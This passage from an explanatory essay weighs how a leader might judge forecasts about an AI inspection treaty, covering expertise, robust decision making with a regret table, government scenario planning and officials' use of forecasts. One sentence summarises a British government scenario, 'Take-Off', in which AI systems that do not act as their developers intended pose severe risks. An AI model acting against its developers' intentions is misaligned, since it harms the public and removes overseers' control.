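Someone who doubts that base rates help with the treaty might prefer specialists or a causal model. Some evidence supports this view. Nuclear specialists beat generalists over 25 years, AI experts underestimated progress in AI less than superforecasters did, and climate models correctly projected temperatures outside past experience.

But expertise often adds little to forecasting accuracy. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joking that the average expert in his studies would struggle to beat an attentive reader of the New York Times, and he calls this a more or less accurate summary of his data. A leader may also hear from the wrong experts, since the forecasters with the biggest media presence in Tetlock's research were the least accurate, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*.

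These results are compatible if expertise helps mainly where outcomes have regular causes that outsiders miss. The leader could then prefer engineers' judgment to the machine's on whether inspectors would notice a hidden data centre. She has less reason to defer to anyone on whether two presidents will sign. That question is more like the border questions in Tetlock's 25-year study, on which specialists had no advantage.

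Another advantage of an explicit model is that a critic can change one assumption and see how the answer changes. This helps the leader find out what she and her advisers disagree about, even if the model's probability is no more accurate than the machine's.

### Choosing an action that works in many futures

The leader could also look for an action that turns out acceptably in many futures, instead of trying to settle which probability is right. This is the idea behind robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues set out in a 2003 book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They designed it for deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on the probabilities, or even how the system works. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) cites the book for environmental planning, and *The coordination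 gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a study that applied the method to British state support for nuclear programmes.

A planner lists possible actions and uses a model to estimate how each would turn out under many combinations of assumptions. For each combination, she can calculate an action's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best action on the list. She then looks for the conditions in which a promising action fails, and changes the action to cope with them. She doesn't ask how likely any conditions are until she knows which ones matter.

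Suppose this search prompts the leader's engineers to suggest more flexible equipment that could also inspect data centres at home. It costs $60 million instead of $50 million. It would still be worth $1 billion with a treaty, and $200 million if there is no treaty but her country starts inspecting data centres. The table shows the net benefit of each action in millions of dollars.

| Action | Treaty | Domestic inspections only | Neither | Largest regret |
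|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Treaty-only equipment | 950 | −50 | −50 | 190 |
| Flexible equipment | 940 | 140 | −60 | 60 |

The flexible equipment is never far from the best choice, and planners can see this without estimating any probabilities. But ignoring probability is also a weakness, because doing nothing would have a regret of $950 million even if the chance of a treaty were one in a billion. A leader who always minimised her largest regret would spend money guarding against any remote possibility that somebody added to the table. To prevent this, planners have to judge which futures are too improbable to include.

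The method can still replace a hard probability with an easier one. The flexible equipment pays for itself on average if

1,000 × P(treaty) + 200 × P(domestic inspections only) > 60

The diplomats' 15% estimate for the treaty is enough on its own to justify buying the equipment. At the machine's 2%, the equipment is still worth buying if the chance of domestic inspections without a treaty is above 20%. So if the leader is confident that the chance is above 20%, she doesn't need to decide whose treaty estimate is right. Domestic regulation has a usable reference class, unlike the treaty, so a machine's tournament record is better evidence of its accuracy on that question.

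### Joining scenarios with forecasts

Governments more often take the simpler approach of writing a few contrasting stories about the future and asking how a policy would fare in each. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026), written for British officials, describes five possible futures. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems that don't act as their developers intended pose severe risks.

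The office built the first edition in 2023 from five major uncertainties, including how far countries would cooperate. Taking two extremes for each produced 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition updates these scenarios but does not estimate how likely each one is.

The office argues that more data or calculation can't resolve deep uncertainty. That may be right about whole scenarios, but it will be clear by 2030 whether some of the events in them have happened, and forecasters can give probabilities for those events. Without any probabilities, a minister whose policy works in four scenarios and fails in the fifth can't tell whether the failure is worth paying to avoid.

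According to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic, a writer on strategic foresight, and Philip Tetlock find scenarios too broad to be useful and forecasts too narrow. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021), they therefore propose combining the two methods. Planners first imagine several futures, then look for events that would show which one is emerging. Forecasters estimate the chances of those events and update those estimates regularly.

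A leader might imagine one future in which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres and another in which they race to build the most powerful AI. Forecasts about the next round of talks or new export controls would help her judge which future is more likely. Machines could update hundreds of these forecasts every day.

This approach also depends less on long-range forecasting. Karger and colleagues expect that the most useful forecasters of existential risks will probably be people who update short-range beliefs well and so guide small, timely policy changes, rather than people who see decades ahead. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends giving regulators the resources to act early and rules that respond quickly to changing conditions.

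A leader who combines the methods must still judge what each early event implies about the distant outcome. Combining them also helps only if she can still act when the signs appear. If inspection equipment takes six years to develop and serious talks start three years before a treaty, a leader who waits for the talks will have no equipment when inspections begin. She can reduce that risk by starting the slowest parts of the work early, provided they are cheap enough to abandon.

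### Do decision-makers use forecasts?

Even an accurate forecast has no value to a leader who never sees it or doesn't know what to do with it. From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market that collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Its forecasts were more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports, yet one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market during that time.

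Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. They sorted the answers into five possible obstacles to using new analytic methods, and one answer could count towards several.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
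| Ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Some analysts feared that numerical forecasts would create a record of their mistakes. One interviewee argued that most major foreign-policy choices don't depend on whether an outcome has a 20% or a 40% chance, though the leader's choice does depend on whether the treaty has a 2% or a 15% chance. Another said that officials struggled to interpret probabilities when they weren't given the reasoning behind them.

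Machine forecasters can give written reasons and answer follow-up questions, which may help with the last complaint. But better software won't give a middle manager a reason to risk being wrong on the record. Many interviewees thought a senior official would have to demand the forecasts, and 60% favoured requiring analysts to mention them and explain any disagreement. The sample was small and included only people who already knew about these programmes, so it shows what informed insiders believed but doesn't establish what caused the failure.

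Others want to fit forecasting into the work officials already do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes that the officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends that US intelligence analysts use forecasting alongside scenario planning and other established methods.

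### What governments do with machine forecasters

There is little public evidence that machine forecasts have shaped government strategy. In August 2025, UKTN's *AI startup that predicts world events emerges from stealth* reported that Mantic, a British forecasting company, believed even human superforecasting had yet to inform the strategy of major governments and corporations. A year later, The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that Mantic had worked for the British government. The article didn't say what the government asked or whether the answers affected any decision.

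The Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis* describes three scenarios for the profession, including one in which AI predicts the results of policies and civil servants help ministers interpret the forecasts. Scenario exercises, by comparison, are already routine. British departments have used the Government Office for Science's AI scenarios to test policies, and Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted the workshop behind Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

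Machine forecasts could also reach leaders through staff who ask a chatbot while drafting a briefing. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports, based on a freedom-of-information request, that the UK Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. The finding covers AI use in general, not forecasts in particular. But if a probability in a ministry briefing came from a chatbot, the minister might not know that a machine had produced it, and nobody could easily score it later.
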